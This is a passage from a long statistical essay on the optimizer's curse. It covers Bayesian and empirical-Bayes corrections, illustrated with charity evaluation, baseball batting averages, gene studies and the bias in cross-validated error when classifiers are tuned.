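If the prior is very wide, the posterior mean gives the raw estimate a weight of almost 1, so ranking projects by posterior means is nearly the same as ranking them by raw estimates. The posterior means are still free of the curse in theory, because the proof assumes that the true values follow the prior. If projects differ as much as a very wide prior implies, errors rarely change the order, and even choosing by raw estimates leads to very little disappointment. If the projects differ less than the executive supposes, the posterior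 means keep some of the curse.

In titotal's example, suppose the evaluator assumes that the charities' true effects have a standard deviation of 200 lives, when it is really 100. The weight is then 0.94 instead of 0.8. The forecast for the top charity averages 215 lives and its true effect averages 183, so the forecast is still about 32 lives too high, compared with 46 originally. If the evaluator instead assumes a standard deviation of 50, the weight is 0.5 and the forecast averages only 114, about 69 lives too low. The evaluator funds the same charity in each case, because applying the same weight to every estimate doesn't change their order.

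People who know little about a field tend to choose a prior that is too wide, so they correct too little. Smith and Winkler suggest treating the prior's own mean as uncertain, which pulls each estimate toward a mixture of the prior mean and the average of all the estimates. With enough similar options, the whole prior can be derived from the estimates.

### Errors and true values that go together

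The correction so far assumes independent errors. The curse is smaller when all the options share an error, as with the two appraisals that rest on one price forecast.

If the projects on a list have similar true values, the differences between their estimates are mostly error, and the highest estimate is highest mainly by luck.

One formula covers both cases when the options are alike in every other respect. Let r be the correlation between any two errors and q the correlation between any two true values. The part of the error that is specific to each option has variance s² = (1 − r)σ², and the part of the true value that is specific to each option has variance t² = (1 − q)τ². The highest estimate stands k√(s² + t²) above the average estimate, where k is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (1.54 for ten). A share s²/(s² + t²) of this lead is error, so the

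expected disappointment = k × s²/√(s² + t²)

The table applies the formula to ten projects whose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of $10 million.

| Correlation between errors | Correlation between true values | Expected disappointment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 |

An evaluator who assumes that errors are independent when they are shared will correct too much, as titotal points out. This applies only if all the options share the error. If several charities on a longer list depend on one flawed study, the flaw raises all their estimates above the rest, and the evaluator will probably choose one of them.

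### Unequal errors change the ranking

When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change which option comes first. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) describes ten boxes of gold coins. The first box has an exact label of 50 coins. To label each of the other nine, someone rolled two twenty-sided dice, subtracted one from the other and added the result to the true number. The nine labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine contain 45 coins, so the first box holds the most.

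The dice errors have a standard deviation of about 8, and the largest of nine such errors averages about 12, so a chooser who knows how the labels came about should distrust a lead of 10 coins. The nine labels also vary about as much as they would from the dice alone, which suggests that the boxes themselves hardly differ.

In a second simulation, titotal raised the standard deviation of the estimation errors from 50 lives to 200 for 15 of the 30 charities, called "speculative", and left it at 50 for the other 15, called "grounded". The true effects of both kinds came from the same distribution as before, so neither kind was better on average.

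The evaluator who picked the highest raw estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time. In about 70% of runs, this evaluator picked the worse of the top speculative charity and the top grounded one. The top speculative charity had an average estimate of about 388 lives, twice the 194 of the top grounded one. But a speculative estimate has a weight of only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the top speculative charity saved about 78 lives on average, while the top grounded one saved about 155. An evaluator who ignored every speculative charity would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest raw estimate.

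After weighting the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, the evaluator chose a grounded charity about 90% of the time and picked the better of the two leaders 75% of the time. This strategy gave the best results of all, though it can only have been slightly better than always choosing the top grounded charity, because the two strategies usually lead to the same choice. With a prior mean of zero, a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded one to rank equally.

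The weight depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences, so it is a mistake to penalise an option for uncertainty alone. If the true effects of speculative charities also varied four times as much, their weight would be 0.8 as well, and the ranking by raw estimates would be correct. A reliable estimate is not a reason to fund something either. As titotal notes, a donor can be quite certain that buying an Xbox will save no lives.

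The posterior variance is wσ², which gives a standard deviation of about 45 lives for a grounded charity and 89 for a speculative one. An evaluator who can afford one more study before deciding will therefore often learn more by studying a speculative charity, even if it would be a poor choice for funding today.

### When nobody knows which estimates are noisy

In titotal's simulation the evaluator knows which charities are speculative. If the evaluator can't tell, a very high estimate is a sign that the charity is speculative, because grounded estimates seldom go so high. The expected true effect is then an average of the two corrections, 0.8 times the estimate for a grounded charity and 0.2 times for a speculative one, weighted by how likely each kind of charity is to produce that estimate. The table shows the result when half the charities are speculative.

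| Estimate | Chance that the charity is speculative | Expected true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 56 |
| 225 | 70% | 86 |
| 350 | 95% | 80 |
| 500 | over 99% | 100 |

A charity with an estimate of 350 is on average slightly worse than one with an estimate of 225. No single weight can correct this, because the order of the estimates is wrong over part of the range.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu built a model of this kind in 2012 to explain why the most successful performers may not be the most able. As Liu and Tsay (2023) describe in *A normative theory of luck*, each performer's success in the model depends on merit and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when people buy a song because others have bought it. Performers differ more in the strength of this feedback than in merit. The very top places therefore go mostly to those who had early luck and strong feedback,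 and performers ranked slightly lower have the highest average merit.

An analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 chart from 1980 to 2008 fits the model. For acts with a top-20 hit, the next single reached an average position of only 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single, so a record label would have done better to sign them. Liu and Tsay found a similar pattern in an exploratory survey of management and psychology academics. As in the table above, it appeared in the middle of the range. Among papers with moderately high citation counts, those with more citations got fewer votes for impact, especially in management.

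### Where does the prior come from?

A company that has recorded its forecasts and results for many similar projects can estimate both variances, but charity evaluators seldom can. Their disagreement over what to do instead began around GiveWell, which recommends charities by estimating how much good a dollar does in each. Many of GiveWell's supporters belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

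Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued that donors should adjust estimates of expected value toward a prior rather than take them literally. He thought people could rarely do this well with an explicit formula. He said the brain draws on a great deal of experience to form a prior, and people who write down only the part they can name and justify may lose much of the prior's accuracy. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. Muehlhauser, who also recommends the Bayesian correction, called the solution "rather straightforward".

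Chris Smith, who worked on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates, disagrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019). He accepts that the curse is a serious problem and that the Bayesian correction may work very well for organisations with plenty of data on past forecasts and results. But most charitable programmes have never been rigorously evaluated, and many causes are too new for such data to exist. Some people propose treating all outcomes as equally likely when they know nothing, but Smith argues that a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution.

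He calls the general use of the correction a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple method that needs something nobody has. The evaluator doesn't know how good a charity is, and the correction requires knowing how good charities of that kind are and how wrong the estimates tend to be.

Smith also argues that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and then run the formula. If Karnofsky thinks that a formal calculation is rarely possible, his intuitions may not be a prior. Smith agrees with much of Karnofsky's advice but would call it ordinary critical thinking, because he thinks the word "Bayesian" gives it undeserved mathematical authority.

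His objection matters most for comparisons between different kinds of charity. In titotal's simulation, the leading grounded charity has an average estimate of 194 lives and the leading speculative one has 388. The grounded charity's estimate falls to 155 after correction, so the speculative one ranks higher if its estimate gets a weight above 0.4. That requires the true effects of speculative charities to have a standard deviation above about 163 lives, instead of the assumed 100. Nobody has measured that spread, and a modest change in the guess reverses the decision.

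Ranking charities by raw estimates, without a prior, does not avoid the difficulty, because it gives every estimate a weight of 1, which is correct only if there is no limit to how good a charity might be. In titotal's first simulation, a prior twice as wide as the correct one still removed about 30% of the disappointment.

Even with guesses for the two variances, the right correction is hard to determine. As titotal points out, the shapes of the distributions matter, because the choice of charity depends on extreme cases. The curse is worse than the formula for normal distributions implies if errors are occasionally enormous, and milder if a few charities really are enormously effective. Evaluators who have already looked hard at the leading charities will have found some of the errors, so their estimates need less correction. A badly chosen correction could do more harm than the curse.

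These problems are largest for causes that rest on guesses about rare events. Smith describes trying to put a probability on whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a complete human brain on a computer. He thinks first of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated a ranking of threats to human survival and found that the top threat's estimated probability was too high by a median factor of more than 50,000. Critics called the model a toy because it assumes that highly probable threats are almost absent and leaves out updating on evidence.

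Smith offers no formula of his own, but he recommends preferring options that look good under several different models, asking experts who think in different ways, and funding work whose results people can see and use to test their models.

Ben-Haim also questions where the probability distributions come from, and proposes a rule that doesn't need a prior. The chooser sets the lowest acceptable value, c, and picks the option with the highest (V − c)/s, where V is the estimate and s is its typical error. This score measures how far wrong the estimate could be, relative to s, before the true value fell below c. Compare a grounded estimate of 150 lives (s = 50) with a speculative one of 300 (s = 200). If the chooser needs at least 50 lives, the grounded charity scores 2 and the speculative one 1.25. If the chooser needs more than 100, the speculative charity scores higher because it has a better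 chance of reaching a high target. The chooser must still guess the size of each error, and the rule doesn't estimate the chosen option's true value.

### GiveWell's discounts

GiveWell does not correct its final figures for the optimizer's curse. It combines its estimates of a problem's size, a programme's effect and the programme's cost into one number, expressed as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to poor households as cash. Several entrants in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work asked it to model uncertainty explicitly. Noah Haber, one of the winners, proposed assigning a probability distribution to every input, simulating the result, and ranking programmes by a low point in the simulated distribution, such as the 20th percentile.

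Adam Salisbury, a senior research associate at GiveWell, replied that its staff already discount the inputs. They apply the largest discount to deworming, the treatment of children for parasitic worms. A follow-up to one randomised trial found that childhood deworming raised adult income by 10%. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, reducing it to 1.3%, because no other study has replicated it and it seems implausibly large beside deworming's smaller effects on outcomes such as years of schooling. The factor for vitamin A supplements is 0.74. GiveWell barely discounts the evidence on seasonal malaria medicine, since it comes from several well-conducted trials with similar results.

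These factors act like the weight w when the prior mean is zero, though GiveWell sets them by judgement, not by formula. In the normal model, a weight of 0.13 implies that the standard deviation of the errors is about 2.6 times that of the true effects.

Salisbury gives several reasons for adjusting the inputs instead of the final figure. People have a better sense of what is plausible for a child's later income than for a multiple of cash transfers. If GiveWell adjusted only the final figure, it could no longer say what it believed about the income effect, and mistakes in the inputs would be harder to notice. A percentile rule on top of the existing discounts would penalise uncertain programmes twice.

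He also objects that a fixed percentile need not match anyone's actual beliefs. If errors are normally distributed, the 20th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations below the estimate. For the two charities above, with estimates of 150 and 300 lives, this rule gives 108 for the grounded one and 132 for the speculative one, so the speculative one still ranks higher. The Bayesian correction gives 120 and 60, which reverses the ranking. For a grounded charity with an estimate of 50, the percentile rule gives 8 and the Bayesian correction 40. Subtracting a fixed number of standard deviations can therefore correct high estimates too little and low ones too much.

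GiveWell found inputs that it had accepted too readily. Insecticide-treated bed nets work less well where mosquitoes have become resistant, and GiveWell estimated resistance from tests of how many mosquitoes die when exposed to insecticide. Within many countries, the results ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell averaged them by country, which led it to reduce its estimate of the nets' value by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. Salisbury thinks that much of this difference is noise and that it may have moved money away from Chad. He suggests adjusting each country's estimate toward its regional average.

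A similar problem arose with the vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in children. GiveWell divided estimated rotavirus deaths by estimated diarrhoea deaths in each region and got 36% for one Nigerian state but 2% for Bihar in India. Yet a trial in India had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%. Salisbury warns that dividing data by age, region and disease at once creates a high risk of selecting on noise.

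GiveWell has also agreed to publish ranges more often. In one example, for bed nets in Uganda, the best guess is 18 times the value of cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th percentile of 27. GiveWell still ranks programmes by the best guess, though it also considers expert opinion, the charity's record and whether the case makes sense without the model.

In titotal's view, GiveWell handles the problem better than any other group in the movement, and discounting deworming further would count the same doubt twice. But titotal suspects that GiveWell still treats each programme in isolation and so favours the more uncertain ones. Whether it does depends on whether its adjusted figures are posterior means. If they are, they need no further correction for the number of programmes compared. But if GiveWell discounts an uncertain programme too little, that programme will still rank too high,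 however carefully staff have examined it.

Salisbury concedes that GiveWell doesn't know whether its discounts are right, because it cannot observe the true effect of deworming on income. GiveWell expects to learn more from follow-up data and from reviews of past grants. Those reviews cover only programmes that GiveWell chose to fund. The same selection misled the executive about her analysts, but it is useful here because funded programmes should, on average, fall short of raw unbiased estimates but not of correct posterior means.

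## Batting averages and gene studies, where the data supply the correction

GiveWell has to guess how widely the true effects of charitable programmes vary. An analyst with many estimates of the same kind, all made in the same way, can work this out from the estimates themselves. In this method, called *empirical Bayes*, the correction still follows Bayes' rule, but the analyst estimates the prior from the data.

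### Eighteen batting averages

A baseball player's batting average is the share of his official at-bats that end in a hit. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tried to predict 18 major-league players' averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 at-bats. They included Roberto Clemente, who reached 45 at-bats on April 26, because they wanted at least one exceptional hitter as a hard test. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats that day or a week later.

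Clemente led the group with 18 hits in 45 at-bats, an average of .400, while the group as a whole averaged .265. For a player with a true average of .265, luck alone gives an average over 45 at-bats a standard deviation of √(0.265 × 0.735/45), or 0.066, which is a variance of 0.0043. The variance of the 18 players' averages was only slightly larger, at 0.0048, so most of the differences between them at that stage were luck.

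The James–Stein estimator uses this comparison to correct each average:

corrected value = z̄ + (1 − (N − 3)σ²/S) × (z − z̄)

Here z is the player's average, z̄ the group's average, N the number of players, σ² the error variance and S the sum of the squared distances from z̄. The large bracket estimates the weight w = 1 − σ²/(σ² + τ²) that the executive gave to her analysts' figures. The formula uses N − 3, even though S/(N − 1) estimates σ² + τ², because 1/S is on average larger than 1 divided by the average of S, so N − 1 would shrink the estimates too far. N − 3 corrects for this exactly when everything is normally distributed.

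For the 18 players, S is 0.0824, so the bracket is 1 − 15 × 0.00433/0.0824 = 0.212. Clemente's corrected average is .265 + 0.212 × .135 = .294.

| Player | First 45 times at bat | James–Stein | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Howard | .356 | .285 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Average of the top six | .348 | .283 | .281 |
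| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |

The later averages are close to the true values, with a typical error of about .023, because each rests on about 370 times at bat. The corrected averages had 28% of the total squared error of the raw ones when both were compared with these later averages. Efron and Morris worked on a transformed scale, on which every player's error has a standard deviation of about 1. On that scale, the total fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the corrected figure was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

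The correction removed almost all the optimism about the top six as a group. It barely improved the estimate for Clemente, whose raw average was .054 too high and whose corrected average was .052 too low. He was an extraordinary hitter, as his earlier seasons had shown, but the formula treated him as one of 18 similar players.

### What James and Stein proved

Charles Stein astonished statisticians in the 1950s by proving that raw estimates of several quantities can always be improved. He published the formula with his student Willard James in 1961. Their theorem covers three or more estimates with independent normal errors of equal size. Shrinking them all toward a fixed point by the right amount lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. (Shrinking toward the group average takes at least four.)

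The proof is short if the error variance is 1 and the fixed point is zero. The corrected value is then z − (N − 2)z/S, where S is the sum of the z². Squaring its error and adding over all the options gives

Σ(z − μ)² − 2(N − 2) × Σ(z − μ)z/S + (N − 2)²/S

The first term averages N, which is the expected error of the raw estimates. For the middle term, integration by parts shows that a normal error multiplied by a smooth function of the estimates averages the same as the slope of that function. The slopes of z/S add up to N/S − 2S/S², or (N − 2)/S. The expected total is therefore

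N − (N − 2)² × E(1/S)

which is less than N if there are at least three options.

The theorem limits only the total error. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a chapter from a later book by Efron, reports a simulation with ten options, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one with a true value of 4. The correction cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13, but nearly doubled the error for the exceptional option, from 1.08 to 2.04. This is a serious weakness, because someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will usually pick the exceptional one.

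Efron and Morris proposed a compromise that limits how far the correction can move any estimate. One version gives Clemente .334, and it predicted the 18 players' averages better overall than the full correction did. In general, such a limit gives up about a tenth of the expected gain in accuracy to avoid correcting outliers too much.

### Tweedie's formula

James–Stein shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. That suits players whose true averages cluster around a middle value, but not a list where most options are worthless and a few are very good. A formula that Herbert Robbins reported in 1956 and credited to Maurice Tweedie works in both cases. Hayashi (2025) notes in *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* that the formula had already appeared in a 1926 paper by Dyson.

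Let f(z) be the density of the estimates, which is the height at z of a smooth histogram of all of them. An option with true value μ produces an estimate near z with a probability proportional to e raised to the power −(z − μ)²/(2σ²). So f(z) is the average of this quantity over the prior distribution of μ, apart from a constant. If z increases slightly, the quantity changes at a rate of (μ − z)/σ² times itself. The slope of f is therefore

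f′(z) = average over μ of (μ − z)/σ² × (density of z given μ)

Now divide both sides by f(z). On the right this gives a weighted average of (μ − z)/σ², in which each μ counts in proportion to its prior probability and to its chance of producing z. By Bayes' rule, those weights are the posterior probabilities. So f′(z)/f(z) equals the posterior mean minus z, divided by σ². Since f′/f is the slope of the logarithm of f, the result is

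posterior mean = z + σ² × (slope of log f at z)

The prior has dropped out. It affects the answer only through f, and anyone with thousands of estimates can see f in their histogram.

An option estimated at z may have a lower true value and a lucky error, or a higher true value and an unlucky error. Where the density is flat, lucky and unlucky errors balance and the estimate needs no correction. Where the density falls steeply, many more options lie below z than above it, so the error was probably lucky. If every option has a true value of zero, f is the normal curve of the errors, whose log slope is −z/σ², and the formula moves every estimate to zero.

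If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², the estimates are normal too, with variance τ² + σ². The log density is then a constant minus (z − m)²/(2(τ² + σ²)), and its slope is −(z − m)/(τ² + σ²). Tweedie's formula becomes

posterior mean = z − (z − m) × σ²/(τ² + σ²)

which is the executive's correction again. Replacing m with z̄ and 1/(τ² + σ²) with (N − 3)/S gives James–Stein.

### The top gene among 6,033

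Gene studies badly need such a correction because they test thousands of candidates and publish the winners. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, cites a 2003 review by Lohmueller and colleagues of 301 studies of 25 reported links between genes and diseases. For 24 of the 25, the first positive report gave a larger effect than the pooled estimate from later studies.

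In *Computer Age Statistical Inference*, Efron and Hastie apply Tweedie's formula to a study that measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, some with prostate cancer and some without. Each gene has a score, z, that measures the difference between the two groups, scaled so that its error has a standard deviation of 1. Gene 610 had the highest score, 5.29.

To find the slope, the analyst divides the range of scores into narrow bins, counts the genes in each, and fits a smooth curve to the counts. The usual method assumes that the logarithm of the density is a polynomial and fits its coefficients by Poisson regression, a standard technique for counts. Differentiating the polynomial gives the slope. A second-degree polynomial is the logarithm of a normal curve, so using one gives the James–Stein correction again. Efron and Hastie used a fourth-degree polynomial, which allows for a tall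 centre and long tails.

| Score | Corrected, normal prior | Corrected, Tweedie's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.77 | 1.96 |
| 5.29 | 1.16 | 4.03 |

Most genes have scores between −2 and 2, and Tweedie's formula moves those almost to zero. It subtracts 1.54 from a score of 3.5 but only 1.26 from the top score, because very high scores are much more common than a normal curve predicts. A normal prior shrinks every score by the same factor. Since most genes do nothing, that factor is 0.22, which makes even the few that probably matter look unimportant.

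Efron and Hastie tested the correction in a simulation with known true values. In each of 100 runs, they drew 1,000 true values from an exponential distribution with mean 1, added normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, estimated the density from the 1,000 results and corrected the 20 largest. The raw estimates were about 1 unit too high on average, while the corrected ones centred on the true values and varied no more than the raw ones. The theory predicts a correction of the same size, because the log density of an exponential distribution's upper tail is a straight line with slope −1, and adding normal errors leaves the slope of the far tail unchanged.

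### Too few neighbours at the top

The formula depends on the density of estimates around a given value, and the highest estimate has few others just below it and none above. According to Hayashi, Efron warned in 2011 that the method is not very accurate for extreme values such as the 99.9th percentile. In a list of 1,000 options, the winner is at roughly that percentile. The simulation check pools the 20 largest estimates, so only one in twenty of its cases is a maximum, and a poor correction for the maximum could go unnoticed.

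The fitted curve at the top depends heavily on the polynomial the analyst chose, as the gap between 1.16 and 4.03 shows. The winner also influences its own correction. If a lucky error puts one gene far beyond the rest, the fitted tail extends to include it and becomes flatter, so the luckiest winners tend to get too small a correction.

With only a few dozen options, it is safer to estimate just the centre and spread of the true values. The James–Stein estimator works well for small groups. With ten options whose true values vary as much as their errors, its expected error is only 20% greater than that of an estimator that uses the exact prior variance.

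The shape of the errors matters too. Researchers with small samples often compute t statistics, which have longer tails than normal scores. Hayashi explains that applying the formula to them directly can increase the bias. Efron's remedy is to replace each t statistic with the normal score at the same percentile.

### Which other cases count

Clemente's corrected average depends on the 17 players listed with him. If he had been grouped with established star hitters, the group mean z̄ would have been higher and his forecast more accurate. His 45 attempts alone don't determine which group he belongs to. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, calls this the problem of "relevance".

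Sometimes an analyst knows which trait makes cases comparable and can use it in the correction. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the example of kidney function, which declines with age, in 157 healthy volunteers. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while a straight line fitted to all the volunteers gives −1.46 at that age. The chapter shrinks each score toward the line, because shrinking toward the overall average would ignore age. The weight on the 55-year-old's own score, calculated from the chapter's figures, is 0.70, and the corrected score is about −0.45.

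Estimates with unequal errors are harder to compare. Efron and Morris studied toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, using blood tests from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. They measured how far each city's number of positive tests was above or below the number expected from its residents' ages. The city with the highest figure was 29% above expectation, but its standard error was 30 percentage points. The next was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. A version of James–Stein that shrinks each city's figure according to its own standard error cut the first figure to 3.5% and the second to 19%. The city that had ranked first dropped to twelfth.

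Tweedie's formula assumes that all the estimates have the same error variance. Analysts often make the variances equal by dividing each estimate by its standard error, as in the prostate study. But the correction then applies to this ratio, and the gene with the highest ratio may not have the largest effect.

Errors can also be correlated, because genes work in groups and a fault in one batch of samples can distort hundreds of scores. *The projack* (2015) points out that most shrinkage theory assumes independent estimates. If every score in a study is 0.5 too high, so is the group average, and James–Stein leaves the full 0.5 in every corrected score. If shared errors raise the scores of some groups of genes and lower those of others, the histogram spreads out, and the method treats part of the shared error as real differences and corrects too little. Hayashi cites work by Tan and colleagues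 that accounts for the correlations when estimating the density.

### Dawid's paradox

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out an oddity in Bayesian corrections. As with the executive's projects, the posterior distribution is the same whether someone picked the option in advance or because its estimate was highest. Classical statisticians insist on adjusting the estimate in the second case. Yet if the prior is very wide, the Bayesian answer is practically the raw estimate, which classical statisticians reject as biased.

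Dawid found nothing illogical in the Bayesian position. He blamed the priors that people use for mathematical convenience, which in his view often have an "unreasonable determinism property". Senn (2013) explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* that someone who states a normal prior with a known mean and variance claims to know as much as if they had measured thousands of treatments, each with an enormous sample. The other nine treatments in a ten-treatment experiment add negligible evidence to that, so it makes no difference that the one in question beat them.

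Senn demonstrated this with a simulation in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008). He drew true values for ten treatments with a variance of 1 and added errors with a variance of 4. In 500 runs he kept one treatment at random, and in another 500 he kept the one with the highest estimate. The winners had higher estimates, but the line relating true values to estimates had almost the same slope in both sets, 0.19 and 0.20, close to the theoretical 0.2.

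The result changes if the ten treatments are related, as similar drugs are. Senn gave each class of drugs its own mean, drawn from a wider population, and let the drugs in a class vary around it. He kept the total variance of the true values at 1. Suppose the error variance is 0.5, the highest of the ten estimates is 3 and the other nine average 1. The table shows the posterior mean for the drug with the highest estimate, calculated with Senn's formula.

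| Variance within the class | 2 drugs tested | 5 drugs tested | 100 drugs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The bottom row is the simple prior, under which the other drugs don't matter. In the top row all the drugs in the class are equally good, so the best one's lead is pure luck and each extra drug pulls its value closer to 1. A variance of 0.75 has the opposite effect, because a good class average counts in the best drug's favour and the drugs differ enough for its lead to be believable. Under each prior, the same formula applies to the best drug as to any other drug with the same estimate and rivals. The result depends on how the drugs are related, and testing a single class can't show how much classes differ.

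In a comment under Senn's 2013 article, Dawid warned that when people choose what to estimate after looking at the data, the sensitivity of the result to the prior "can be enormously inflated". Efron and Hastie make the related point that a prior for a long list must be right for all 6,033 genes together, and that a flat prior that seems harmless for one gene implies that the whole set varies without limit.

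Yekutieli simulated 100,000 true values, most of them very close to zero, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. A standard test selected the 932 estimates more than 3.11 from zero. With the correct prior, 95% posterior intervals contained 95.3% of the selected true values. With a flat prior, they contained 95.1% of all 100,000 true values but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

### When selection changes the answer

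Yekutieli disagrees with Dawid even when the prior is correct, arguing that the way selection works can itself call for an adjustment. In his example, students' true abilities have mean 0 and variance 1, and a test measures them with an error variance of 1. A college admits everyone with a positive score. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, the ordinary posterior mean. Admitted students were lucky on average, but they are also more able than average, and the posterior mean already accounts for both.

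Now suppose that every student, however weak, ends up with a positive score. *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes by García Rasines, describes this as drawing the ability once and then drawing scores until one is positive. The group is no abler than the population, so the selection favors only good luck, and the best prediction for a score of 1 falls to 0.10. Likewise, if a laboratory repeats an experiment on one drug until it gets a good result and reports only that result, a reader who uses the ordinary posterior mean will be too optimistic.

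Choosing the best of many genes or projects normally resembles the professor's case, since each option has its own true value and appears once. The right prior is then the only adjustment needed, which is why García Rasines considers empirical Bayes a natural fit for such problems. Senn gives an exception, in which a researcher splits 200 measurements of one treatment at random into ten batches of 20 and reports the best batch. All ten batches have the same true value, so it would be wrong to use a prior that treats them as ten separate draws.

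Hayashi recently tried to reduce the dependence on the prior by applying Tweedie's formula to the output of a Bayesian model, so that the analyst needn't specify how the true effects are distributed. The corrected scores looked good in six simulated settings, but this method also has a problem in the tail. With 10,000 random draws from the posterior, it can't produce a score beyond about 3.7, so it can't tell the most extreme cases apart.

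García Rasines describes a 2022 method by Woody, Padilla and Scott that gives the prior a smaller role. It starts from confidence intervals that already allow for selection and uses an estimated prior only to divide the permitted error between the two ends, so that the intervals are as short as possible on average. In an example where 90% of the true values were zero, this shortened them by 12%. The method estimates the prior for each group of options from the other groups, because using the same data to estimate the prior and build the intervals would make the intervals invalid. With the data kept separate, a poor estimate of the prior makes the intervals longer than necessary but doesn't make them wrong more often.

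## Reporting the error rate of the best-tuned classifier

Empirical Bayes corrects a winner's estimate by comparing it with those of many similar cases. Machine-learning researchers usually test the winner on examples that played no part in choosing it instead.

A *classifier* is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as blood samples into healthy and diseased. It learns from examples whose class is known, and its true error is the share of new cases it would get wrong. Most classifiers also have settings that the learning procedure doesn't choose. In *tuning*, researchers try several values for these settings and keep the one that makes the fewest errors. Because they pick the value with the lowest measured error, the optimizer's curse makes the reported error too low.

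A classifier's error rate on its own training examples is a poor guide to its error rate on new ones, because it may have memorised the training examples. When examples are scarce, researchers use *cross-validation*. They divide the examples into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been tested on once. In the extreme version, called leave-one-out, each part is a single example.

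### Forty samples with nothing to learn

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how tuning affects this estimate. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 20 samples from each of two classes, and gave every sample 6,000 random numbers in place of gene measurements. The numbers had the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%.

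They tuned two kinds of classifier. "Shrunken centroids" averages the measurements in each class, pulls both averages toward the overall average by an adjustable amount, and assigns a new sample to the nearer one. A support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary between the classes, and its two settings control how closely the boundary follows the training samples.

| | Shrunken centroids | SVM |
|---|---|---|
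| Average cross-validated error of the best setting | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Average error of that classifier on 20,000 new samples | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Data sets on which the best setting's error was below 30% | 18.5% | 22.2% |

Varma and Simon explain the gap with a calculation. Suppose all K settings have the same true error, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If the estimates are independent, the lowest estimate is below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 99.9% for ten settings. In practice, all the settings are evaluated on the same 40 samples, so the estimates are correlated and the probability is lower.

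The size of the gap is also plausible. An error rate based on 40 independent coin flips has a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points. The 12.2-point gap for shrunken centroids is about 1.5 times that, which is about what the best of ten independent settings would gain by luck on average.

Other shortcuts bias the error estimate more. If researchers use all the samples to pick the genes that best separate the classes, and cross-validate only afterwards, they can get errors close to zero on pure noise. Varma and Simon also found the problem in the papers that introduced the two methods they studied. One paper had used the test data to help choose the setting, and the other had published only the lowest cross-validated error. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) describes a continuing tendency to report this lowest error as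 the tuned model's performance.

The remedy is to treat tuning as part of training. In *nested cross-validation*, the researcher sets one sample aside, tunes from scratch on the other 39 with a separate cross-validation, trains the version with the lowest error on those 39, and tests it on the sample set aside. Repeating this for all 40 samples gives an error rate for tuning and training together. The statistician Mervyn Stone had described the same method in 1974.

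On noise, nested cross-validation gave shrunken centroids an average error of 54.2%. Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on the SVM with different data, in which 10 of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes, and got 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%. Van Hasselt presents 41.7% and 54.2% as if they described the same classifier, but 41.7% is for the SVM and 54.2% is for shrunken centroids.

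Varma and Simon attribute the extra 4.2 points to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That may explain the SVM result, but on noise the true error is 50% regardless of sample size. Van Hasselt attributes the extra points to tuning that sometimes picks the wrong setting, but on noise all settings have the same true error.

A likelier cause is that leaving out one sample unbalances the classes, so the training set has 19 samples from that sample's class and 20 from the other. An average over 19 samples is slightly noisier than one over 20, so it tends to lie farther from any new point, and the classifier leans toward the wrong class. With 6,000 equally weighted measurements and no shrinkage, it would be wrong about 62% of the time. The 54.2% is therefore not typical of nested cross-validation. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019) reports simulations on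 noise in which nested cross-validation stayed at chance level whatever the sample size.

### Why no estimator of the maximum is unbiased

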